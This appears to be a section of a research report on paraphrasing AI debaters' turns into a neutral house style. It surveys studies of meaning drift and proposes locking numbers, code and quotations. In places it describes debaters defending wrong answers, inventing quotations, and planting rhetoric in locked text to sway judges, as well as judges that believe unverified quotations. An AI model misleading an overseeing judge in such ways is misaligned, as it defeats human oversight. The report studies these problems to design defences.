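In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a general language model, GPT-4. They gave it Wikipedia's policy and 200 biased edits to neutralise, using four versions of the prompt. On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It also added an average of 8.0 words per edit and removed 5.8, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

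| Prompt | Share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | Share of GPT-4's removals that the editors also made |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the text, then rewrite it | 89% | 29% |
| The same, changing only what is necessary | 82% | 36% |
| Rewrite directly | 77% | 37% |
| The same, changing only what is necessary | 67% | 47% |

Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped, but it also made the model miss more of the words that editors had removed. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because it treats the Wikipedia editors as always right. In one case, the editors kept the word "gimmick" and GPT-4 removed it, which seems like an improvement. The experiment used a GPT-4 version from January 2024, and current models may be better at limiting their edits.

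One example shows why the extra edits would matter in a debate. The original text said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim. One of GPT-4's versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them, and another said only that it "provides services". All three rewrites were meant to be neutral, but an opponent would need different evidence to refute each one.

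Models also misjudged reported speech when the researchers asked them to detect bias. They marked one sentence as biased even though it only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. Debaters often describe each other's arguments, so a paraphraser that reacts to single words could tone down an accurate report of an opponent's insult. Leaving direct quotations unchanged wouldn't help when the debater reports the insult indirectly.

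Readers can prefer a rewrite without noticing what it lost. In a blind comparison by Ashkinaze and colleagues, 147 crowdworkers chose GPT-4's rewrite as more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's about 70% of the time. Participants in an experiment by Ziegenbein and colleagues ranked the model trained only for appropriateness first in 45% of cases, although it had the lowest rating for preserving meaning. A few of them complained that this model had reversed or neutralised the writer's position, sometimes by changing a "not" to an "is" and sometimes by adding counterarguments and concluding that every point of view deserves consideration. Such a conclusion may calm an online forum, but in a debate it would give up part of the debater's case.

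Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix this by training Llama-3.1-8B to edit more like a person. They argue that language models scatter changes throughout a text, so that one change often makes no sense without another, while people tend to make self-contained edits. Their model suggests edits within single sentences. An edit counted as successful only if the new sentence stayed close to the old one in meaning, remained grammatical and resembled typical human editing, with standards drawn from 172,692 human edits. The rest of the training reward depended on how appropriate the whole argument became. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as fully rewritten ones.

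Self-contained edits would be useful in debate because a checker could reject one bad change and keep the others, instead of sending the whole turn back. But the test for whether an edit preserves meaning is an embedding measure with a fixed threshold. An edit that drops a "not" might change the score too little to fail, so a debate system would need a stricter check.

The other recent work also points towards smaller edits. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives a model a list of permitted edits for making Wikipedia sentences neutral. The model may use only information already in the sentence, must choose the most direct and minimal rewrite, and must leave the sentence alone if no permitted edit applies. A house style for debate should include that last rule, since a model that has to return a rewrite may change a sentence that was already neutral. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a toolkit that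 marks each biased phrase, explains the problem, suggests a replacement, and also produces a neutral version of the whole text. Users choose between several models according to whether they care more about leaving unbiased text alone or about finding every biased phrase, so the trade-off seen in GPT-4's edits evidently remains.

### What rewriting removes and what it leaves

Layout is the easiest thing to remove, but the paraphraser can add it back. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several open models to improve student essays and other short arguments. They examined the output of one model, Llama 3.1, by hand and found that it often added a heading to each paragraph and sometimes used bullet points. Asking for a neutral house style should produce less of this than asking for improvements, but a program should still strip the layout again after the rewriting.

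Rewriting is also fairly good at removing loaded adjectives. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the biased sentences that models detected most easily tended to contain an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant". Bias in verbs is harder to remove. Pryzant and colleagues found that their systems had particular trouble with words like "exposed" or "proves", which present a claim as settled and are also the words most likely to matter in a debate.

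Rewrites need an explicit length limit. The models that Huber and Niklaus tested shortened most texts, by between 5% and 37% on average, but made very short arguments about 40% longer. A debate turn of 100 words may be short enough for a model to lengthen it too. Across all the texts, rewrite length correlated with original length at 0.84, so a debater who wrote more than its opponent would usually still have the longer turn after rewriting.

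Models may also copy some of the style they are supposed to replace. When Llama 3.1 was used to improve students' essays, it reproduced their stylistic peculiarities, and where a student had included references, it invented more. It also used longer words than the students had. Two reviewers who compared a sample of the texts without knowing which was which preferred the improved versions 79% of the time. A neutral house style has to rule out this added polish.

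Rewriting mostly preserves a text's points and their order. When Llama 3.1 rewrote first drafts of student essays, it merged sentences between five and six times per essay on average, but deleted or added a whole sentence less than once. It usually kept their paragraph structure. It also left weak arguments in place, as a debate paraphraser should, including one about self-driving cars that follow confusing GPS directions down a flight of stairs.

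A debater can therefore still influence the judge through framing and examples. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" and "one patient in ten dies" are both calm, accurate sentences, and a faithful paraphraser must keep whichever one the debater chose. It must also keep a vivid story about a single patient if the debater offers it as evidence. But the opponent can at least respond to these choices, by giving the other half of the statistic or pointing out that one patient proves little.

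## How meaning changes when a model paraphrases an argument

A rewrite can cause meaning drift, an unintended change in what a debater claimed, how strongly they claimed it, or how their claims connect. The change is easy to miss because the new sentence usually reads well and looks close to the original.

### Eight changes that can decide a debate

A paraphrase could change the meaning of Debater A's turn about the medical trial in several ways. Debater A claimed that the trial "almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms", and dismissed Debater B's 12% figure as noise. To illustrate the remaining changes, suppose Debater B also wrote "Patients who took every dose had fewer bad outcomes", and Debater A replied "Even if the treatment prevented some bad outcomes, its side effects would outweigh that."

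| Change | Original | After drift | Effect on the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "almost certainly rules out" | "rules out" | Debater B can refute the claim with a remote possibility. |
| Widened scope | "The trial rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points" | "The treatment never helps patients by more than 3 percentage points" | Debater A now has to defend a claim about people unlike those in the trial. |
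| Lost condition | "unless dropout differed between arms" | Nothing | Uneven dropout looks like a refutation, when Debater A had already allowed for it. |
| Correlation turned into cause | "Patients who took every dose had fewer bad outcomes" | "Taking every dose prevented bad outcomes" | Debater A can object that careful patients may be healthier anyway. |
| "If" read as "only if" | "rules out a benefit, unless dropout differed" | "rules out a benefit only if dropout was equal" | Any difference in dropout now defeats the claim. |
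| Concession turned into a claim | "Even if the treatment prevented some bad outcomes" | "The treatment prevented some bad outcomes" | Debater A has given up the point in dispute. |
| Detached rebuttal | "my opponent's '12% relative reduction' is noise" | "The '12% relative reduction' is chance variation" | The judge may think Debater A is disowning a result of its own trial. |
| Near-synonym for a technical term | "dropout" | "non-adherence" | Patients who stop taking a drug can stay in the trial, so this is a different problem. |

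The "only if" error is more serious than it looks because it changes which case Debater A's claim covers. Debater A originally claimed that the trial rules out the benefit if dropout was equal, and left open what follows if dropout was unequal. The new version commits Debater A to a claim it never made, that the trial doesn't rule out the benefit if dropout was unequal. It also drops the claim Debater A needed about equal dropout.

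Researchers have studied some of these changes in science reporting. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) sorts them into changes in causality, certainty, generalisation and sensationalism. It also separates uncertainty about a number ("approximately 50%"), about how widely a finding applies ("mainly observed for") and about whether the finding is true ("possibly associated with"). A paraphraser could keep a "probably" but attach it to the wrong kind of uncertainty. The categories don't cover concessions or rebuttals, which matter much more in a debate than in a news story.

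The judge may miss some distinctions even when the paraphraser preserves them. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) started with separate levels for "may cause" and "is associated with", then merged them because earlier research had found that general readers struggle to tell them apart.

One rewrite can make several of these changes at once. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three language models revised essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021. One student concluded that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the conclusion no longer followed from the reason given. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until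 it could implement the cars efficiently. The models also saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes but can hardly explain the reversed comparison.

### How often a paraphrase changes certainty

The best measurements concern hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings, each one sentence long. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each paraphrase with its original without knowing which was which, and marked which expressed more certainty on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. Writing *c* for the certainty of a text, the difference for each pair is:

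δ = *c*(paraphrase) − *c*(original)

The distortion rate is the share of pairs where δ is not zero. It ranged from 37.5% for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.0% for Llama 3.3. When the models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it ranged from 24.3% to 38.3%.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Tentative sentences were affected most. Across the science tasks, which also included rewriting findings as news, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the findings that started out least certain. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On the radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 19.0% of cases and its smallest version in 25.8%, but Claude Opus 4.7 changed it almost as often (27.4%) as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (29.1%).

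These rates probably overstate the problem, because a slight difference in certainty counts as much as a large one. People also disagree about what counts as a difference. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, so the measure is usable, even though what it measures is not well defined.

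*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked annotators whether rewriting had changed the meaning of claims in academic text, and found a milder result. The annotators agreed that meaning had rarely changed, though they disagreed about which claims were affected. The rewriting models had also been told to preserve meaning. Someone could easily decide that "almost certainly rules out" and "rules out" mean the same thing, while noticing that the second sounds surer. That judgment is sensible for most purposes, but not in a debate that has narrowed to whether the trial leaves any room for a benefit.

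Instructions reduce distortion, but not by enough. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty, the average distortion rate for scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to about 40%. The models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. This removes the bias on average, but an individual debater's claim can still come out stronger or weaker than the original. The sample house style's rule about keeping the debater's level of confidence would probably have a similarly limited effect without a separate check.

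Paraphrasing can also weaken a claim. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that an added qualification can correct an exaggeration, but can also introduce a doubt that isn't in the source. If a paraphrase changes "rules out" to "appears to rule out", Debater A's argument becomes weaker even though Debater B hasn't rebutted it.

Not every writer raises the certainty of a finding when restating it. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in the news, and its results went against the usual view that journalists remove hedges. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found the same for abstracts, but also found that journalists overstated findings from the limitations sections of papers. This overstatement is the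 more worrying result for debate, because debaters are often arguing about a limitation.

### Summaries are a different case

The need to be brief can justify leaving a detail out of a summary, but not out of a paraphrase. The best-known study of widened scope concerns summaries, so its numbers don't carry over directly to debate.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping the limits on who a result applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models overgeneralised much less often. For medical articles, the odds of a broad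 conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by experts. All of these models are now at least a year and a half old.

In one original conclusion, a weekly dose of dulaglutide was better than placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes who might also be taking certain other drugs. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option". The model may have dropped the 26 weeks for brevity, but brevity can't explain the word "safe", which makes the sentence longer and adds a claim that wasn't in the original.

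The changes in tense are the most relevant to paraphrasing. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". This doesn't shorten the text, so a paraphraser could easily do it too. In a debate, it would turn Debater A's claim about one trial into a claim about the treatment in general.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. The instruction that Belem and colleagues found useful specified what to preserve, which suggests that a house style should list the changes to avoid instead of asking for accuracy in general. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models differed between the two studies.

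Headlines compress even more than summaries do. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented a correlation as a cause in 17.5% of the headlines it wrote for research abstracts, compared with 22% in an earlier study of press releases written by people. Models are not always worse than people at this, but paraphrases of debate arguments need to be more accurate than press releases.

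### Why models change the meaning

Meaning changes partly because models tend to use common phrasing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous version. The wording became steadily more predictable until most models were alternating between two similar versions. The text also became more predictable to a model that hadn't written it, which suggests that different models tend towards the same phrases. In one example, the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In later versions, it stops a "simple majority" from "dominating the minority". Removing "steamrolling" fits the house style. But replacing "opposition" with "minority" can change the meaning, because the people who oppose a particular bill are not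 always the minority party, and a debater may have chosen "opposition" for that reason.

Compression is another cause. The house style tells the paraphraser to delete padding, and it can mistake hedges and conditions for padding. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs explained only part of the rise in certainty.

The evidence that models smooth over claims they find surprising is weaker. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and how the paraphrases changed the claims. The models may instead have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, and the models distorted radiology sentences less. If so, paraphrasing would be more likely to distort arguments in fields where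 careful writers hedge but most popular writing doesn't.

Training models on human ratings may also make their paraphrases sound more certain, because raters may prefer answers that sound decisive. Earlier research found that this kind of training makes models express more certainty when they answer questions, but nobody has shown that it has the same effect when they paraphrase.

In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, all three models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The shift could reflect a shared preference for certain phrases or a shared opinion, and it would be hard to tell which. A shared opinion would do more harm, because it would favour one side.

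### When a rewrite gets rewritten

The paraphraser rewrites each turn only once, but it can rewrite the same claim several times. Debater B reads the restyled version of Debater A's claim and restates it to attack it, and the paraphraser rewrites that restatement. When Debater A defends the claim in the last round, the paraphraser rewrites it again.

The effect of repeated paraphrasing seems to depend on the material. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the scientific findings five times in a row, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. With the radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words, so later paraphrases had more hedges left to remove. A heavily hedged argument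 might also keep gaining certainty over repeated paraphrases.

Paraphrasing can also change facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times and found that factual accuracy kept falling. In one of their examples, repeated translation into Thai and back turned a lorry driver's fine for letting slabs fall onto a passing car into a $50,000 payment to a small car that had hit a rock. This is an extreme case, because no debate would run for 100 rounds and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

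Mohamed and colleagues also found that repeated translation lost fewer facts when they made the model's word choice less random. But in the study by Belem and colleagues, removing the randomness made expressed certainty drift more, mostly upward. A single randomness setting may therefore not fix both problems.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. Each model made a substantial edit and then undid it, so a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average. These tasks involved reorganising long files, which is harder than paraphrasing a 150-word turn. On the shortest documents, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content. Scores have risen fast, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4,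 released 16 months later.

The pattern of the errors is more useful for debate than their number. The models often went several rounds with almost no loss, then ruined a large part of the document in a single round. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage.

A simple precaution is to have debaters use their original turns when they restate their own claims, even though they respond to the restyled versions of their opponent's turns.

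### How small losses add up

Even a low rate of drift can affect most debates. Three rounds give six turns, and a dense turn of 150 words might make 12 claims, or 72 in the whole debate. If each claim survives with probability 0.98, and what happens to one claim has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them survive is:

0.98<sup>72</sup> ≈ 0.23

More than three debates in four would contain at least one altered claim.

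| Chance that each claim survives | Chance that all 72 survive | Altered claims per debate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Nobody has measured how often paraphrasing changes the meaning of debate arguments. The closest figures come from tests by Belem and colleagues on whole documents, where models changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports and 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts. Some of these tests involved summarising or simplifying, not just paraphrasing, and nobody has properly checked the scoring method. The figures also count only changes in certainty, not other changes in meaning. An assumed rate of 2% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

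The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong, because errors cluster. A paraphraser that misunderstands a turn may get everything in it wrong. If the 2% error rate came entirely from one turn in 50 being completely wrong, then about 89% of debates (0.98<sup>6</sup>) would have no altered claims, but each of the others would have at least 12. In principle, the share of debates with no altered claims could be anywhere from 0% to 98% without changing the error rate for individual claims. The average of 1.4 altered claims per debate is the same in every case, so it is the safer figure to quote.

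Errors clustered in a few turns would be easier to deal with, because a checker is more likely to notice a ruined turn than a missing "almost", and the system can reject the whole turn. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that large failures are common in long editing jobs, but the certainty results show that small, scattered changes happen too.

Most of these changes won't affect the verdict. A debate may contain 72 claims, and the verdict may depend on only two of them. But the debaters spend their last round on the most disputed claims, and those are likely to have the most conditions attached.

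### When drift hurts one side more

The same error rate can do much more harm to one debater than to the other. Suppose that the meaning of a plain claim survives paraphrasing with probability 0.995 and that of a hedged claim with probability 0.905. Debater A makes 24 plain claims and 12 hedged ones, and Debater B makes 36 plain ones. The average survival rate over the debate is still 0.98, but all of Debater A's claims survive only 27% of the time, compared with 83% for Debater B, even though the paraphraser applies the same rules to both.

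A long chain of reasoning is fragile under paraphrase because losing any step breaks it. If Debater A's conclusion needs ten steps and each independently has a 98% chance of surviving, the whole chain has about an 82% chance. If Debater B instead offers ten separate reasons, each sufficient on its own, B can lose several and still have a case. Paraphrasing therefore favours simple arguments over careful ones, which is worrying because debate is meant to settle questions too hard for the judge.

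Drift doesn't necessarily favour the liar. A debater defending a false answer may also rely on hedges, for example by writing that a study "may suggest" a benefit. If the paraphraser changes this to "shows", weak evidence looks strong, but the opponent can attack the inflated claim. The original debater can then fairly object that it never claimed that much.

Drift can also hurt a debater who has strong evidence and words its claims firmly. In the study by Belem and colleagues, models often made tentative findings sound more certain and sometimes made confident ones sound less so. If the paraphrase changes both Debater A's "almost certainly" and Debater B's "possibly" to "probably", the judge can't tell that Debater A has much better evidence. Debater A could explain the difference in its next turn, but a 20-word correction would use a fifth of a 100-word limit.

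## Keeping formulas, code, numbers and quotations intact

Replacing one ordinary word with another often does little harm, but small changes to formulas, code, numbers and quotations are more likely to cause errors. Changing < to ≤ can invalidate a proof or make a loop run one extra time, and a wrong digit in a page number sends the reader to a page without the evidence. Models don't always follow an instruction to copy such material exactly, so it is safer for a program to lock it before the paraphraser starts.

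### Why similarity scores miss these errors

A changed digit barely affects most similarity scores. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, tested BERTScore, which matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in another and averages the similarities. Two sentences that differed only in whether revenue had risen by 2% or 20% scored 0.97 out of 1. BERTScore also rated 4% and 40% as more alike than 3.56% and 4%, apparently because "4" and "40" share a digit. In a harder test, it had to pick which of two sentence pairs contained the smaller numerical change. With systematic edits, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

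BERTScore relies on an old language model, but newer embedding models have a similar weakness. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers that look alike often get more similar embeddings than numbers close in value. Negation can be just as hard to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

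Parsing the text works better. To compare recipes, Laban and colleagues used a program to extract each ingredient's amount and unit. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in scores from parsers like this one. A debate checker could extract numbers and units the same way, though arguments are less regular in format than recipes.

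### Locking a turn step by step

1. **Find the spans.** Search patterns find numbers, dates, citations and quotation marks. A parser, which is a program that analyses the structure of code or formulas, finds where each fragment begins and ends. Each number should include its unit and any comparison word, such as "above" or "at least".
2. **Insert placeholders.** The program replaces each span with a label that shows its type, and stores the original text.
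3. **Paraphrase.** The paraphraser rewrites the rest. It must use every placeholder once and write no numbers of its own.
4. **Check the placeholders.** The program rejects the draft if a placeholder is missing, repeated or invented, or if a new number has appeared.
5. **Restore the spans.** The program puts the stored text back.
6. **Check the claims.** For each span, the checker compares the restored sentence with the original to confirm that the span still belongs to the same claim, with the same unit and comparison word.

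After the second step, Debater A's turn about the medical trial looks like this:

```
The trial ({SIZE_1}) almost certainly rules out a benefit {LIMIT_1},
unless dropout differed between arms; my opponent's {QUOTE_1} is noise.

SIZE_1  = "n = 412"
LIMIT_1 = "above 3 percentage points"
QUOTE_1 = "'12% relative reduction'"
```

The paraphraser rewrites the sentence around these labels, and restoring the spans gives the same restyled turn as before. Hiding the values also prevents the paraphraser from converting the 3 points into the 12%, or the reverse, but it may write an awkward sentence around a hidden value.

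Code works the same way. Suppose that two debaters disagree about whether this Python function correctly adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

Debater A writes, "Anyone can see this is hopelessly wrong. `range(len(prices) - 1)` stops before the last price, so `total([5, 7])` returns 5 instead of 12." The program locks the function, both code fragments and the numbers 5 and 12. The restyled turn begins "The function is incorrect" and keeps the second sentence. If the code weren't locked, a paraphraser might mistake the "- 1" for a slip and delete it, which would remove the bug the debate is about.

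### What locking misses

A paraphrase can preserve a number but attach it to the wrong thing. Suppose Debater B writes that the bad outcome occurred in "20% of untreated patients and 17.6% of treated patients". If the paraphraser swaps "treated" and "untreated", each placeholder still appears once, in its original order, but the treatment now seems to cause harm. The program could prevent this by locking the whole phrase "20% of untreated patients", but locking more text leaves more of the debater's style for the judge to see.

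Comparison words are easy to lose if the program locks only the number. For example, changing "at least 40 patients dropped out" to "about 40 patients dropped out" rules out 90 dropouts, which the original allowed. A fixed list of such words catches most cases, but it can miss phrases like "no fewer than" or "40, if not more".

A formula can also stop matching the prose around it. Suppose Debater A writes that with *m* patients in each arm, the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the result) is σ√(2/*m*). The paraphraser changes the *m* in the prose to *n*, but the formula is locked and keeps its *m*. The judge has already read that *n* = 412, the size of the whole trial, and may put 412 into the formula instead of 206. The standard error would then be about 29% too small, and the trial would look more precise than it is. The program can prevent this by locking every symbol from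 a formula wherever it occurs in the prose.

Changing the words around a quotation can change what it seems to mean. Suppose a father in a story jokes, "We came to save souls," and a debater quotes the line with the verb "jokes". If the paraphraser changes "jokes" to "states", the quotation is still accurate, but it now seems to show that the family are missionaries. Changing "reports" to "admits" has a similar effect. The checker therefore has to compare the speaker and the verb as well as the quoted words, so it must test meaning as well as match characters.

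### How often models make these errors

Nobody seems to have measured how often a model damages numbers or formulas when it paraphrases an argument. The nearest evidence comes from work on editing, quoting and citing.

In the long editing tasks set by Laban and colleagues, weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the best models' errors were mostly mistakes in material they kept, which are harder for a reader to notice because nothing is missing. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. The models did worse with natural language and with specialised documents such as earnings statements.

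Quotation accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with verbatim quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched exactly, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, which would be minor faults in a veterinary answer, but a paraphrase inside quotation marks is still a false quotation. A debate paraphraser should make fewer errors than these models because it only has to copy quotations from a short turn. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on a small, cheap model to copy quotations without locking.

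GPT-5.4's exact-match rate is low partly because it often shortens excerpts with an ellipsis. Counting these excerpts as matches raises the rate to 93%. But a debate checker shouldn't accept them, because an ellipsis can turn "was not shown to be safe" into "was … shown to be safe". *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a related error, in which GPT-5 was asked for the last three sentences of a speech but joined pieces from different places. Each piece matched the source, so a checker that looked at them separately would have accepted the result.

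Models can get citations wrong even when they have all the information they need. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gave models the raw material for legal citations and asked them to apply the standard format. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, but its incorrect citations were on average 21.1 single-character edits away from the correct ones. Many of the faulty citations would still have led a reader to the right source. Constructing a citation is harder than copying one, and there is no reason for a debate paraphraser to attempt it.

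Rewritten code can be tested by running it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had a model restyle Python solutions, for example by replacing loops with more compact expressions, to make it harder for judges to recognise their own work. They then ran the restyled code on each problem's test cases and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's.

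The true error rate could be higher than 2%, because tests only catch differences on the inputs they include. If a rewrite fixed the bug in `total`, a test with the prices 5 and 0 would miss the change, since both versions return 5. Mahbub and Feng were right to compare the new output with the original program's output. Comparing it with the correct answer would reward the paraphraser for fixing a bug that one debater is trying to point out.

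Unlike an experiment, a debate can't discard a debater's code, so the better default is to lock the code and let an automatic formatter standardise only its spacing and line breaks. A parser can then confirm that the program's structure hasn't changed. This leaves some traces of the debater's style, but the judge sees the code that the debaters are arguing about.

### Verified quotations in debate experiments

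A judge who can't read the source has to take everything in the debate on trust except the verified quotations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories and highlighted the verified quotations in yellow. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A side panel listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how the evidence fitted together.

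Khan and colleagues labeled AI debaters' quotations with a program that converted each quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for an exact match. The program ignored quotations that the debater hadn't put in tags. Kenton and colleagues used a similar system in their 2024 experiments and told judges not to trust text that was only in ordinary quotation marks.

These labels seem to matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations. With only the quotations, it was more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, because free prose helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. But the model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being instructed not to.

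The simplest way to keep the labels valid is to verify the quotations in the original turn, lock each one together with its label, and run the check again after restoring the text. The paraphraser must not join two quotations, shorten one, or put quotation marks around a debater's own summary. It must also keep quotations that failed the check marked as unverified. If it turns one into an ordinary sentence, the judge loses the warning that the debater may have invented the evidence.

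Technical debates need a stricter matching rule. Removing punctuation is harmless in most fiction, but it turns "3.5%" into "35", so a quotation with a missing decimal point would still match. The program should keep decimal points, minus signs and percentage signs.

It also shouldn't use a language model for the check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. In about two-thirds of the errors they missed, the models claimed that the page "expressly states" or directly supports the point. Some of the passages quoted the cited authority word for word. When GPT-5 wrongly approved one of these in the harder cases, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, which a simple text search would have shown.

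Even a perfect match only shows that the words are in the source. A debater can still choose a misleading line or leave out the sentence that explains it, and the opponent has to point this out. Kenton and colleagues encouraged debaters to expose misleading passages by listing this among the judging criteria.

### Rhetoric inside locked text

Locking also lets debaters put rhetoric where the paraphraser can't change it. Debater A could write that the "experts" behind the 12% figure were mistaken, and the quotation marks would preserve the sarcasm. In a debate about code, a debater could add the comment "provably correct, as any competent reviewer will confirm" next to a faulty line. Mahbub and Feng told their restyling model to change only the code and not the comments, so such a boast would have survived. There seems to be no published test of how such comments affect a debate judge.

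| Possible rule | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lock only quotations that match an agreed source or an earlier restyled turn | Sarcastic quotation marks and invented praise | Many debates have no agreed source, so the paraphraser may reword genuine quotations. |
| Limit the length of quotations in each turn | Long passages of borrowed rhetoric | Some evidence only makes sense with the text around it. |
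| Remove comments from code | Boasts next to the code | The judge loses useful explanations, and some comments are instructions to other software. |
| Give variables and functions neutral names | Names such as `verified_total` | Descriptive names help the judge follow the program. |

The first rule has the strongest argument for it, because it doesn't protect anything a debater has made up. It also applies to quotations from the opponent. Debater A can quote '12% relative reduction' if those words appeared in Debater B's restyled turn. If they appeared only in B's original turn, quoting them would show the judge wording that the paraphraser had removed.

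A strict limit on quotations is riskier. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A debater defending such an answer may need several passages to establish one point, while the opponent needs only one misleading line.

Rewriting comments is better than deleting them. The program can take them out of the code, have the paraphraser rewrite them in the house style, and put them back. Python's parser normally ignores comments, so comparing the parsed code before and after will show whether the code itself has changed. Text that the code prints, such as an error message, is harder because it is part of the code's behaviour. A debater could put a boast there, and neutralising it would make the code fail any test that compares the output.

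## What to do with expressed confidence

The sample house style keeps "almost certainly" in Debater A's turn about the medical trial, but there is a good case for deleting it. Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, so they can claim near-certainty whether or not the evidence supports it. But some speakers sound surer when they are more likely to be right. If debaters do too, deleting such phrases would remove a useful guide to which claims to believe when the judge can't check most of them. The better choice depends on how well debaters' confidence matches their accuracy and on how judges react to that confidence.

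### Conditions belong to the claim

A hedge such as "unless dropout differed between arms" states when the claim applies, so the paraphraser has to keep it even if it removes expressions of confidence. It can tell the two apart by deleting the words and checking whether facts that didn't refute the claim before would refute it now. If the "unless" clause is deleted from Debater A's claim, Debater B can refute the claim by showing that dropout was unequal, whereas deleting "I am convinced that" doesn't change which facts count for or against it.

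Some probabilities are also part of an argument's content. "A treated patient has a 17.6% chance of a bad outcome" is a claim about patients, not about the debater's confidence.

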